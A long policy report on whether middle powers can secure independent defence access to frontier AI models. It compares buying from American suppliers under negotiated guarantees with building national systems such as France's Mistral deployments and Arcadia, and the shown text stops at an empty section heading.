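# Can middle powers secure independent access to frontier AI for defence?

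## What independent access to frontier AI means for a defence ministry

Independent access to frontier AI is a state's ability to keep using the most capable AI models, for military and other purposes, even when the companies that make them or those companies' governments object. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can write, program and reason over documents, whereas a narrower model might only spot tanks in photographs. In late 2026 frontier models come from a handful of companies in the United States and China, and other governments rent or license them. In June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, and users in allied governments lost them without warning (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026).

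States in this position are called middle powers. International-relations scholars have never agreed on a definition of the term, but in the debate about AI it means a state with substantial military and economic power that hosts no developer of frontier models. In practice, this covers the advanced economies other than the US and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies frontier developers using a threshold from a Californian statute, 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, the one-off computation that produces a model. By outside estimates, no company headquartered in any of the twenty jurisdictions had crossed that threshold by 30 July 2026.

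France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train and release general-purpose models, but the estimated compute behind them (the chips, data centres and power that AI needs) falls short of the threshold. That threshold is rough, because it measures effort rather than ability, and a fixed number will fall further behind the frontier as training runs grow. A defence ministry in either country can still turn to a domestic company that knows how to train such models, though not to one that trains the best. Britain narrowly misses out because its best-known laboratory, DeepMind, is foreign-owned. Google bought it in 2014, for around $500 million according to the London think tank Chatham House.

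### What armed forces use large models for

Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Euronews (2026) that European forces have used AI for about ten years in personnel, logistics and maintenance, often with very simple models. Staff can now ask large language models, in plain words, to do almost any desk job, and the American forces have gone furthest in making them available. The Pentagon opened a platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of three million when it announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. The work is mostly routine. OpenAI lists summarising policy, drafting and reviewing contracts, and writing internal reports and compliance checklists, all on unclassified material.

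The same tool suits intelligence work, because an analyst can question a whole archive instead of guessing at keywords. Planning staffs have begun to use AI in exercises. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that some 550 people at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre used the Maven Smart System, an American command platform from Palantir. The system automated the scripting of events and the opposing side's moves, as the centre's commander explains in NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

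Maven's main job is fusing data. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* explains that under Link 16, a NATO data-sharing standard from the 1990s, each radar shares only the echoes it classes as real targets and discards the rest. Newer systems such as Ukraine's Delta combine the raw echoes with drone video and intercepted signals, so that faint traces on several sensors can together reveal a target that no single sensor could confirm. Much of this is signal processing and narrower machine learning. The language model answers users' questions about the combined picture, summarises it and drafts options. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* relays reports of how much this can speed up a war, with the American version of Maven helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

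Defence staff also use these systems to build software. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that NATO staff had built just under 50 applications inside Maven by spring 2026, and that Pentagon personnel had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself.

European institutions already rely on American models to find and fix security flaws, a task closely related to writing code. NATO's communications agency has used up to 300 billion tokens (word fragments) a month from OpenAI's cybersecurity models, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026). The same article describes a review in which the EU's cyber agencies ran several models over 27 software projects. The models flagged 88 possible flaws, and the software's maintainers confirmed 95% of them.

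AI adoption across Europe remains patchy. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Tallinn defence think tank ICDS, nevertheless treats the ability to use advanced models without the US as a necessity for European allies, because coordinating strikes, electronic attack and other operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace will depend on them.

### The layers underneath

A military AI system rests on a stack of layers, and a different party may control each one.

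Chips are the bottom layer. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, puts the American share of the world's AI compute at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. *Sovereign AI* (2026), an essay by Julie Belião, puts Europe's share at under 5%. A European force that has bought American-designed chips owns them and can run them for years, but its future deliveries could be cut off. The next layer up is the data centre, with its power supply and technicians, and it is the easiest layer for a ministry to control itself.

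Cloud software, the next layer up, pools many machines and shares them out among users. The main suppliers are American hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a survey of EU countries and Britain by the Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank. The survey rated 16 countries, including Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom, at high risk because their defence bodies buy directly from American providers. Seven more, including France and Italy, depend on those providers indirectly, through European contractors. Only Austria looked more or less independent. The survey used procurement notices and ministry websites, so it shows who has a contract but gives little indication of whether office email or a targeting system depends on it.

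A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the finished model to get answers, which is called inference. Most frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access to the models, which are called closed models. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models.

The application is the software the officer sees, with its maps, feeds and access permissions. NATO's operational headquarters uses Palantir's Maven, and NATO is also assessing Lattice, a platform from another American company, Anduril, for its air command, as Defence24 reported. The top layer is operational data, such as tracks, reports and orders, which only the force itself can supply. A typical European force therefore owns its data and can own its building, but relies on outside suppliers for most of the layers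 in between.

### Four ways a model reaches a user

The simplest arrangement is an online service. The user sends a question to the supplier's computers, which run the model and return an answer. NATO's use of OpenAI's cyber models is an example. The customer can use the newest version on the day of release but can lose access just as quickly, because it has no copy of the model.

A sovereign cloud keeps data and operations inside a chosen territory, but how much control that gives is disputed. Amazon runs one for Europe. France has stricter certification rules, which cap non-European ownership of the provider at 24%. Two French-owned ventures, Bleu and S3NS, meet those rules or were set up to do so. Bleu runs on Microsoft's technology and S3NS on Google's. Belião considers the legal protection real but notes that the underlying software is still American. Cori Crider, head of the Future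 of Technology Institute, calls the hyperscalers' own offers "sovereign-washing" because the companies could not update the software under sanctions.

An air-gapped licence goes further, as the supplier installs its software on machines at the customer's site with no connection to outside networks. Google Cloud (2025) announced such a sale to NATO for the alliance's analysis and training centre. Germany's armed forces are due to have two of these installations by the end of 2027, according to heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*. Both will be in the forces' own data centres, according to Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr*.

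Last, a ministry can hold the weights itself, by downloading an open-weight model or getting a copy from a domestic developer, and nobody can then recall them. Chatham House judges reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" for a middle power than reliance on foreign closed ones. Belião cautions that the weights reveal little about the training data or how to reproduce the model, and that the ministry still needs chips to run it.

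### What "independent" has to cover

CSET says that policymakers lack a language for partial sovereignty and treat a country's AI as either wholly its own or wholly foreign. Sovereignty is better assessed with four separate questions.

*Can the supplier or its government switch the system off?* Access can end suddenly, when a company closes an account, or slowly, when a licence lapses. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) adds that the supplier could covertly slow the service or lower its accuracy, but gives no instance of this happening to a military customer. Such interference would be hard to detect, and a ministry could guard against it only by regularly testing the model on a fixed set of questions.

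The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel American companies to produce data stored anywhere in the world. The Next Web's *Europe's cloud dependency is a political risk, not just a technical one* notes that the act gives them no automatic access, only the power to demand data through legal process. Whether they can see a ministry's data therefore depends largely on whether the company can access it.

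A foreign supplier or its government can limit how a defence ministry uses a model. The contract can forbid some uses, and the developer may have trained the model to refuse others. Export law can also restrict use, and ECFR gives an example from conventional weapons. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, but Ukraine could not at first fire them at targets in Russia, because the mission-planning software and data fell under American arms rules and needed Washington's approval.

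*Can the supplier withhold the next version?* Buyers of other weapons already face a similar dependence. Gupta writes that India needs French authorisation to make substantive changes to its Rafale fighters because France kept the source code. With AI the problem recurs much more often, because new models appear every few months.

Holding a model's weights does much to settle the first three questions but does not help with the fourth. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a similar boundary. They argue that states with little AI capability now could gain control over inference, deployment, data and governance, but could not train frontier models at the leaders' pace, mainly because of the cost.

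### One headquarters, four answers

Suppose a command headquarters runs Gemini on an air-gapped Google system in a national data centre. Google sells this combination and names Singaporean government agencies among the early customers. The answers below are based on Google's standard conditions, the *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*. A ministry with some bargaining power may well have obtained better terms.

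Nobody can remotely switch off the disconnected version of Google's cloud system. The company's product page, *Google Distributed Cloud*, describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". But the ministry still depends on its contract and on Google's staff. When the contract ends, it must stop using Google's models and delete them, including any version it has retrained on its own classified material. Nobody else may use that version, but it still counts as a Google model. Generative models such as Gemini come only in installations that Google operates. The ministry sends its questions through an interface, holds no licence to the model and may not download any part of it, even though the weights are stored on machines in its own building. If Washington forbade Google to serve the ministry, the operators would presumably have to leave, and the ministry would have a working machine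 it had no right to use. A researcher at the Future of Technology Institute cites a Swedish estimate that American cloud software would keep working for up to 30 days after sanctions before its licences expired, but it is unclear whether that holds for a disconnected site.

A ministry's position is much better on data. Google undertakes not to train models on the customer's data without permission, and an American court order would yield little if Google had no link to the machines. The people who run the machines could still expose the data, so a ministry would want them to be its own cleared nationals.

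Google's standard terms include a list of prohibited uses, which Google can revise. They also bar the customer from using Gemini's output to replace a Google model or create a similar one. This rules out an obvious way for a ministry to prepare for a cut-off, which is to train a fallback model on Gemini's output and keep it running under the ministry's own control. Google could not easily detect a breach inside a disconnected system unless its operators noticed. Gemini would still refuse the requests Google trained it to refuse, because that training is in the weights.

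The headquarters is weakest in its access to new versions of the model. A new model reaches an air-gapped site only if the supplier delivers it, and Google's clause promising prompt updates covers only customers who operate the software themselves, which Gemini customers cannot do.

If the headquarters also uses Maven, the ministry has to put the same four questions to its supplier, Palantir, and the answers may differ. NATO's version of Maven accepts any model, including those of Mistral and Meta, so replacing Gemini there might be fairly easy. Replacing Maven itself would take longer. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, and the French army has tested its own command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise.

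## The case for buying from American companies and negotiating guarantees

The headquarters that runs Gemini on a disconnected Google system works under terms that Google wrote. Some analysts want middle powers to focus on changing such terms and leave others to build frontier models. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, makes the fullest case for this in *Import Imperatives*. He argues that governments should sign several long-term contracts for the best models and keep weaker ones of their own in reserve.

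Leicht has since moved partway towards the opposite camp. After the American export order took two Claude models offline in June, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) set out how a coalition of democracies could build its own frontier model for about $500 billion. Leicht argued that the project makes sense only for governments convinced both that the frontier is decisive and that Washington is unreliable. Leicht still called access deals "our best shot" and expected no treasury to pay for the alternative.

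### Why import the best instead of building something adequate

Leicht expects a country with inferior AI to fall behind in business, government and security, but the security argument is the most relevant to a defence ministry. Hostile states and criminals will have AI close to the best available, because they can steal models, bypass their safeguards or download open ones that are nearly as good. More advanced models help both attack and defence, so a country whose AI is weaker than its enemies' is less secure. Cyber defence is the clearest case, since whoever finds a flaw in a network first can exploit it or fix it. In one US government test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* (2026).

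Leicht admits that nobody knows how thin the margin between attacker and defender will be, and claims only that a thin margin is likely enough to make giving up the best models irresponsible. The argument is much weaker for drafting contracts and summarising policy, which is what armed forces mostly use language models for today.

Leicht thinks the US and China already outmatch every other country in the capital, energy, chips and talent needed to build frontier AI, and in the revenue that pays for the next round of development. The most ambitious middle-power projects aim at the computing capacity America had a year earlier. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, applies the same reasoning to Australia. It cites a forecast that training a frontier model will cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027, and notes that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South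 Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions without producing a model that matches the American or Chinese leaders.

Leicht's $500 billion is much larger than the Australian figure because it covers four years of chips, data centres, staff and experiments as well as the training runs. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford that sum together. The claim that middle powers "cannot build" frontier AI therefore means that no government is likely to pay for it.

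A half-funded attempt to build a national AI developer may be worse than none. A government that has put a few hundred million into one will tend to wait another year for results, because admitting failure is embarrassing. It may also push its own institutions onto inferior tools to keep the company in business. Leicht supports this only with a joke about French officials who struggle with a home-grown video-call program and then pick up the phone, so the risk is plausible but undocumented. Leicht would still give such companies modest support, provided it never displaces imports.

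### Why being a good customer is not enough

Leicht explains in *Cut Off* why a large market does not guarantee access to frontier AI as it did to office software, though European officials sometimes assume it will. Another software licence costs Microsoft almost nothing, but every answer from a frontier model uses scarce chips, so foreign customers compete with American ones for capacity. Prices for a given level of ability fall quickly, but this does little for a buyer who needs this year's model rather than last year's.

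Leicht identifies three dangers and a remedy for each. First, a supplier may raise its prices or sell a weaker version of its model. Customers can protect themselves by owning the software that connects models to users, so they can switch models. Second, a supplier short of chips may ration its foreign customers. States cannot stockpile AI, so Leicht recommends buying from data centres in several countries and having some at home. Third, and most serious, a supplier may cut off access entirely, which no contract can rule out. For that case, Leicht recommends running national-security applications on secure domestic machines, under suitable contracts with developers, with a company such as Mistral as a shared European fallback.

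The "align" option in Chatham House's survey of strategies is a deeper commitment, in which a state ties itself to one superpower's technology in return for access, preferential treatment and lower costs. Chatham House thinks this can be the most rational choice for states with acute security threats, limited technical capacity or close existing ties to the superpower. It also warns that the junior partner may have to accept the superpower's standards and has few options if priorities in Washington or Beijing change. Leicht's plan is much more cautious because it includes several suppliers and reserve models.

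Buying from American companies and negotiating guarantees both depend on the seller wanting the sale. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), by Leicht and three co-authors, urges Washington to help sell chips, models and applications to treaty allies before China can offer a credible alternative, and to use diplomacy to address buyers' worries about sovereignty. If American officials accept that reasoning, they too have an interest in supplying allies reliably.

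### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO has already bought AI this way. Its communications agency, NCIA, finalised the purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025 (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The system is for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations and uses Maven for data fusion, targeting and planning.

NATO's purchase from Palantir took six months from the statement of the requirement, among the quickest in the alliance's history, and NATO's agency expected the system to be first used within another 30 days. A spokesperson for NATO's operational headquarters told Janes (2025) that allies had agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition and that nine member nations were already using the system. NATO could move fast partly because the US Army had paid for much of the development. According to AFCEA, the army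 gave Palantir a five-year contract worth $480 million in 2024 and later raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion. NATO's agency announced its purchase without giving a price.

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who heads NATO's transformation command, said in May 2026 that no European rival could deliver in time. This is the central point for advocates of buying American, because a commander who needs a system this year cannot wait until 2030 for a better-governed one. Maven's rollout in NATO supports the claim about speed. Its NATO team connected 15 systems in less than a year and got permission for it to run on the alliance's secure network in under six months. Janes (2026) reported that by March 2026 Maven was running at the operational headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in the Netherlands, and that the command in Norfolk, Virginia, would be next. Its military value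 is less certain. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, said that users were "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

Buying from Palantir has not shut European companies out. Firms from France, Germany, Finland and Britain have connected their products to Maven, and a NATO innovation programme chose ten more prototypes from 425 applications. But those companies now reach NATO's headquarters through Palantir's platform, which will make Palantir harder to replace. The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* explains that the two countries agreed in August 2026 to examine a European alternative. The German armed forces have also excluded Palantir from their defence cloud procurement.

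### Google's disconnected clouds

The German forces, NATO, Britain and Australia have all bought from Google. Google valued the British contract at £400 million (Google Cloud, 2025) but described the NATO contract only as "multi-million-dollar". The British terms keep the defence ministry's data on UK territory and under the ministry's direct control, and Google is hiring a specialist team in Britain to manage the system. Britain bought the system partly to share classified information with the United States, according to the UK government's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened*.

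Germany's arrangement is a framework agreement between Google and BWI, the state-owned company that runs the armed forces' IT. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) signed a multi-year standing offer with Google for air-gapped cloud, which it expects to bring ongoing upgrades. NATO is still looking for suppliers, and in June 2026 it invited bids for a prototype cloud to hold material up to NATO SECRET. One of the two lots requires complete physical isolation (NATO, 2026).

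These contracts give strong guarantees about where data is stored and who can access it, but they guarantee much less about models. NATO's air-gapped system includes Gemini and machine translation, but not necessarily the full range of Google's AI features, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, Google Cloud says it has no single "sovereign" product. It says it tailors different products to customers who want control over data, software or operations, with cost as one of the considerations.

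German critics think the Bundeswehr has bought too little control. In heise online's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr*, the Green politician Konstantin von Notz points to Microsoft's reported blocking of an email account belonging to the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after American sanctions. Arne Schönbohm, a former head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, would have used German companies such as SAP. Google and BWI reject the concerns. The email case is only loosely comparable, because the prosecutor's account was an online service and the German clouds won't be connected to Google. A sanctions order would more likely affect the licence, technical support and access to the next model.

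### What a guarantee could contain

No middle power is publicly known to hold a binding guarantee of access to frontier models. Several have obtained something close to one, and the clauses advocates have proposed show what a full guarantee would look like.

Under Leicht's preferred bargain, a country offers cheap power and quick permits for a large data centre, roughly a gigawatt within one to two years. In return, the American company promises equal treatment, meaning it will sell that country every model it sells at home. If the company broke its promise, the host could withdraw the power and leave the data centre idle. If Washington intervened, American companies with billions at stake would lobby for an exemption. Leicht told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that no existing deal included such a promise. The bargain also covers only commercial products. Leicht expects equal treatment for governments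 to be much harder to win, because Washington would first want proof of cybersecurity and of distance from China.

The United States Studies Centre wants trusted allies to get access first. Failing that, it would restrict the most powerful models to national security agencies and vetted organisations that use them for defence, much as OpenAI already varies access to its cyber model by user and purpose. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement in June 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). The closest existing scheme is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos for cyber defence. Anthropic widened it in June to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Membership is discretionary, so Anthropic or Washington can withdraw it, and it can come late, as it did for Australia, which waited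 two months for Mythos.

**Notice periods.** Advance warning of a cut-off would give a ministry time to move its work to a fallback model. Chatham House recommends a similar measure, a formal agreement specifying when either side may suspend the arrangement. But a company can promise notice only of its own decisions, so protection against an export order would have to come from the US government. No ally has announced such a clause.

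Buyers could ask to keep a model's weights on allied soil, with the right to go on running the last delivered version after a contract ends or Washington forbids further service. NATO holds weights this way, and Germany and Britain will too if they run Gemini on their disconnected systems, but none of them is known to have that right. Google's standard terms require customers to stop. American companies have reasons to refuse, since a thief who copied the weights would have the whole product. Leicht therefore advises would-be buyers to improve the security of their data centres before they ask.

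Britain has tried hardest to secure guarantees through treaties between governments, with mixed results. Leicht thought the UK-US Technology Prosperity Deal, which combined data centres with wider cooperation, was a step in the right direction. It stalled after American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025, and OpenAI then pulled back from its planned British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht therefore prefers contracts with companies, which the US government cannot so easily trade for concessions on farm goods.

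A newer partnership links an AI taskforce in Britain's defence ministry with the Pentagon's chief AI office. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) found no published timetable, budget or list of projects for it.

Britain has won one narrow concession on the testing of AI models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates them. By mid-October it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British testers can again see models before release, but this gives British forces no right to use them, and the administration, which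 changed its position within three weeks, could change it again.

The American AI Exports Program makes it easier to sell American AI abroad, but it does not promise buyers that deliveries will continue. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips and data systems to models, security and applications. The Commerce Secretary approves proposals that serve the national interest. Foreign companies may join a group unless they come from China or another country of concern. Approved groups can get faster export-licence reviews, introductions to foreign governments and help with federal financing. The Atlantic Council adds that the programme will integrate partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. The faster reviews would help buyers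 if Washington began to require licences for models.

Chatham House presents the United Arab Emirates as the model of aligning with the United States from a position of strength. Abu Dhabi became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the data-centre programme led by OpenAI. It used its capital, energy and location to win investment and access to advanced models, but gave up its hopes of full technological independence, and its money reinforces American dominance. Leicht, by contrast, argues that the Emirates could barely persuade Washington to let them import the necessary chips and were in no position to ask for more.

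The visible benefits are consistent with either account. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) mentions nationwide access to a chatbot, which is much less than an assured supply of models to the armed forces. Few other middle powers could make the same deal, because few have as much spare energy and state capital to offer.

### The June cut-off and the advocates' reply

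Political alignment with the United States did not give European governments reliable access to frontier models in June 2026. In the last week of that month, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains and critical minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the White House was restricting their access to frontier models at the same time.

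Leicht replies that the episode would not have broken a promise of equal treatment, because American users lost the models too. Leicht also argues that if Washington considers a model safe enough for every American business, it has little security reason to keep that model from allied ones. But the order barred foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. A company able to sort its users by nationality might have cut off only foreigners. Armed forces also want models that never reach the open market, and a promise of equal commercial treatment would not give them access to those.

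Advocates also expect American companies to defend their foreign customers, and events in June offer some support. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had called for an end to the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, and Washington lifted them after 18 days. But Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime, so the protest may not have been the reason. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, also cited a Wired report that Washington had imposed the restrictions partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to an allied customer, South Korea's SK Telecom, which officials accused of ties to China. Leicht replies that allies must meet shared security standards before they can expect access to restricted models.

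The United States Studies Centre sees the events of June as a reason to negotiate sooner. It quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who expects an American licensing system with no consistent rules. The Centre argues that allies that help write the rules now may still get priority and independent technical review before a model is blocked. They can also remind Washington that hoarding models makes it look unreliable as a supplier and security partner.

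Leicht concedes more in *The Moonshot*, which says that under the present administration, whatever its economic interests, "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI". The case for buying then rests on the fallback models and domestic machines that Leicht wanted from the start, and on the hope that complete cut-offs stay rare. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that every strategy short of building a frontier model is a bet, and that a country that hedges enough of its bets will "probably end up fine".

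## The case for national models and national military software

Anton Leicht's plan keeps weaker models on domestic machines in case the United States cuts off access to stronger ones. Supporters of national systems instead want their armed forces to use domestic AI every day, and want the command software around the models to be nationally owned too. France has pursued this since 2017, with long delays. Germany moved in the same direction in 2026, when its armed forces ruled out Palantir for their own data platform.

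### What a state gains by owning its systems

An AI system helps a headquarters most when it can search all of the headquarters' information, including intelligence reports, and few ministries want foreigners to have access to that material. France's chief of defence staff argued in Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) that control of data will be central to sovereignty and that France cannot leave that control to China or the United States. A disconnected foreign system also keeps data in the country, but under Google's standard terms the ministry would lose its retrained models when the contract ended. A ministry that holds a domestic model's weights without such a clause can keep improving it for years.

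The US government cannot order a French company to stop serving the French army. On 19 June 2026, days after the American order that took two Claude models offline, the French armed forces minister declared defence AI an essential security interest. The ministry wants full control of the technology from design to deployment, according to AASSDN's *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026). Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states depart from normal market rules on arms purchases to protect such interests, so the declaration may make it easier for France to buy from French companies without an open competition.

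Armies also want models that know their own doctrine. The French army has developed a language model for staff officers called Berthier, which summarises information, retrieves operational data and helps draft possible courses of action, according to UNDEF's *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*. The company Racine.ai has published a similarly named model, *Berthier-Mistral-Military-24B* (2026), which may have no connection to the army's. Racine.ai took an open-weight Mistral model and trained it further on about four billion tokens of public military text, with a focus on French and NATO doctrine. The resulting model scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the original on a test of military knowledge, which is a modest gain. Any army could try the same with an American open-weight model. The need for a model that knows national doctrine is therefore a good reason to hold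 a model's weights, but a weak reason to train one from scratch.

The legal argument applies more to software than to models. France and Germany have ratified the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which sets detailed rules for protecting civilians during attacks, but the United States has not. Whoever writes targeting software has to build in some interpretation of the rules, and a state that holds the code can check that interpretation and change it.

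Supporters also want to preserve a domestic industry. Loïc Mougeolle, whose French start-up Comand AI sells battlefield software, told Bloomberg that a country misses an opportunity every time it buys a non-European product. His company would benefit if governments agreed. But a ministry can switch to a domestic supplier only if one exists, and small defence software companies rarely survive without a first customer at home.

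### Mistral in the French armed forces

France created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024. The government budgeted €130 million that year for the strategy behind it and planned to double that amount by the end of its current multi-year defence spending law. In March 2025 the French armed forces ministry announced a first protocol between AMIAD and Mistral. It covered joint research, including on robotics and models that run inside equipment, and the development of some products for the forces.

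A larger agreement followed in December 2025. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* describes a three-year framework, run by AMIAD, whose value the ministry did not disclose. The agreement gives all the armed forces access to Mistral's models, software and services. It also covers the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace laboratory and the navy's hydrographic service, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). The agreement sets the terms on which these bodies can order, but does not show how much they have bought.

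Mistral's models can run on the ministry's own machines or in a private cloud. The ministry also has Asgard, which it describes as the most powerful classified AI supercomputer in Europe. Asgard is the obvious place for secret work, because a model there can handle classified documents without Mistral seeing them. This gives France good protection against data exposure and a foreign veto. However, France's access to newer models depends on how fast Mistral improves, and Mistral is still behind the frontier.

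So far the work resembles what the Pentagon does with American models. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and supporting Pendragon, a robotic combat unit. Army Recognition expects most of the benefit to come from summarising, translating and cross-referencing the paperwork a staff receives, though it infers this from Mistral's product range. The ministère des Armées also has an in-house platform, GenIAl.intradef, which answers questions, summarises and translates documents, transcribes speech and reads text from images. Its chat model has extra training in the ministry's vocabulary. None of these office tasks obviously needs the best model in the world.

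### Artemis and Arcadia

France has had much more trouble with the software around the models. The procurement agency, the DGA, launched Artemis in 2017 to give military intelligence a French equivalent of Gotham, the Palantir analysis platform that had impressed officers in Afghanistan. Athéa, a joint venture of Atos and Thales, took over in 2019. By 2021 a member of parliament was calling the project unworkable. *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, from The Wald Brief, reports that by several estimates it had cost more than €120 million by 2024. The ministry considered cancelling it, but technicians in military intelligence argued that they had no credible alternative.

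Accounts of what Artemis can do today differ. Thales' *ARTEMIS.IA* advertises more than 50 applications and over 100,000 users in the French ministry, and says the platform runs on a secret network as well as on restricted and public clouds. A senior officer who supervised the project told the Wald Brief that it now works, but a military engineer told the same newsletter that it could not yet designate targets. The two accounts are compatible if Artemis mainly stores, combines and searches data and lets others build applications on top. Those functions are useful but are only part of what Maven does.

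The army is trying to build the rest with Arcadia, which it is developing with Mistral, Thales, Airbus and Safran.AI. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, calls it "our response to Maven". Each command post has its own servers, linked to the others in a mesh, so that the surviving posts can keep working if the enemy destroys one or cuts its connection. Justel contrasts this with a system that relies on a distant central cloud. He also says that NATO's Maven uses different databases from the American version and performs less well, though he is promoting a rival system. If he is right, foreign buyers get a worse product even when relations with the United States are good.

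The army has taken Arcadia to exercises in Romania and France. The French exercise, Orion 26, tested new command technology for an army corps and a division in a scenario where a hostile state invades a NATO member, according to Ebbutt's *French Army tests new C2 approach during Exercise 'Orion 26'*. In June 2026 France took Arcadia to a NATO exercise in Poland designed to test whether allied systems can exchange data. Such trials show that the software runs and connects to other systems, but not how it compares with Maven in war.

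Justel says that Arcadia follows NATO's standards for linking national networks and that Maven has not integrated them. Palantir replies that Maven follows the principles of those standards and that the company is working with NATO on certification.

French officials have given several delivery dates. In April the commander of the 1st Army Corps told Ruitenberg (2026), in *France readies AI-powered combat data management similar to US Maven*, that a system could be ready for exercises in September 2027. In November the DGA's deputy head promised some contracts by the end of 2026 and a version for field use by mid-2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. Lausson (2026), in *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines*, expects no entry into service before the end of 2027. These dates need not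 conflict, since a field version could come before formal service. After Artemis, the latest date seems the safest to plan around.

National software can also leave a ministry dependent on a national supplier. Previously, one manufacturer received the whole system, closed it to competitors and kept the data, which Justel wants to avoid. Arcadia is supposed to have an open architecture so that any company can connect its product. Thales nonetheless built a contender in five months and plans to bid on every layer of the system, according to La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026). The DGA is reviewing its contract clauses so that it can force suppliers to accept open architectures and AI from start-ups, La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports. In 2025 the French forces cancelled a troubled command-software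 project led by Thales and Sopra Steria and instead bought SitaWare, a Danish product that other armies were already using.

### Replacing Palantir at the domestic intelligence service

France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, belongs to the interior ministry rather than the military, but its experience shows how long a state can wait for a national alternative. The service adopted Palantir's Gotham software after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and officials long described the software as temporary, according to Ynetnews' *France moves to cut Palantir ties in tech sovereignty push*. In 2024 a French company, ChapsVision, beat Thales and Atos to the first part of a contract to replace Gotham. The second part was still open in May 2026.

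Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced the switch on Instagram in June 2026, four days after Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. The announcement did not speed up the change. Palantir had signed a three-year extension the previous December, according to The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash*. Palantir's French deputy chief executive said the company already knew the next renewal would go to a French provider. If the extension runs to term, the temporary solution will have lasted about thirteen years.

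ChapsVision is nevertheless the best evidence for the industrial argument. Founded in 2019, the company grew by buying 29 others and combining their products into a platform called Argonos. A Bloomberg analyst put the DGSI contract at $100 million or more, a large sum for a company with revenue of €200 million in 2025. The contract also gave ChapsVision a reference abroad, and DGSI officials have recommended Argonos to their European counterparts. Politico reported in May that Germany's domestic intelligence service had picked it over Palantir, though the service declined to comment.

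### Germany's refusal

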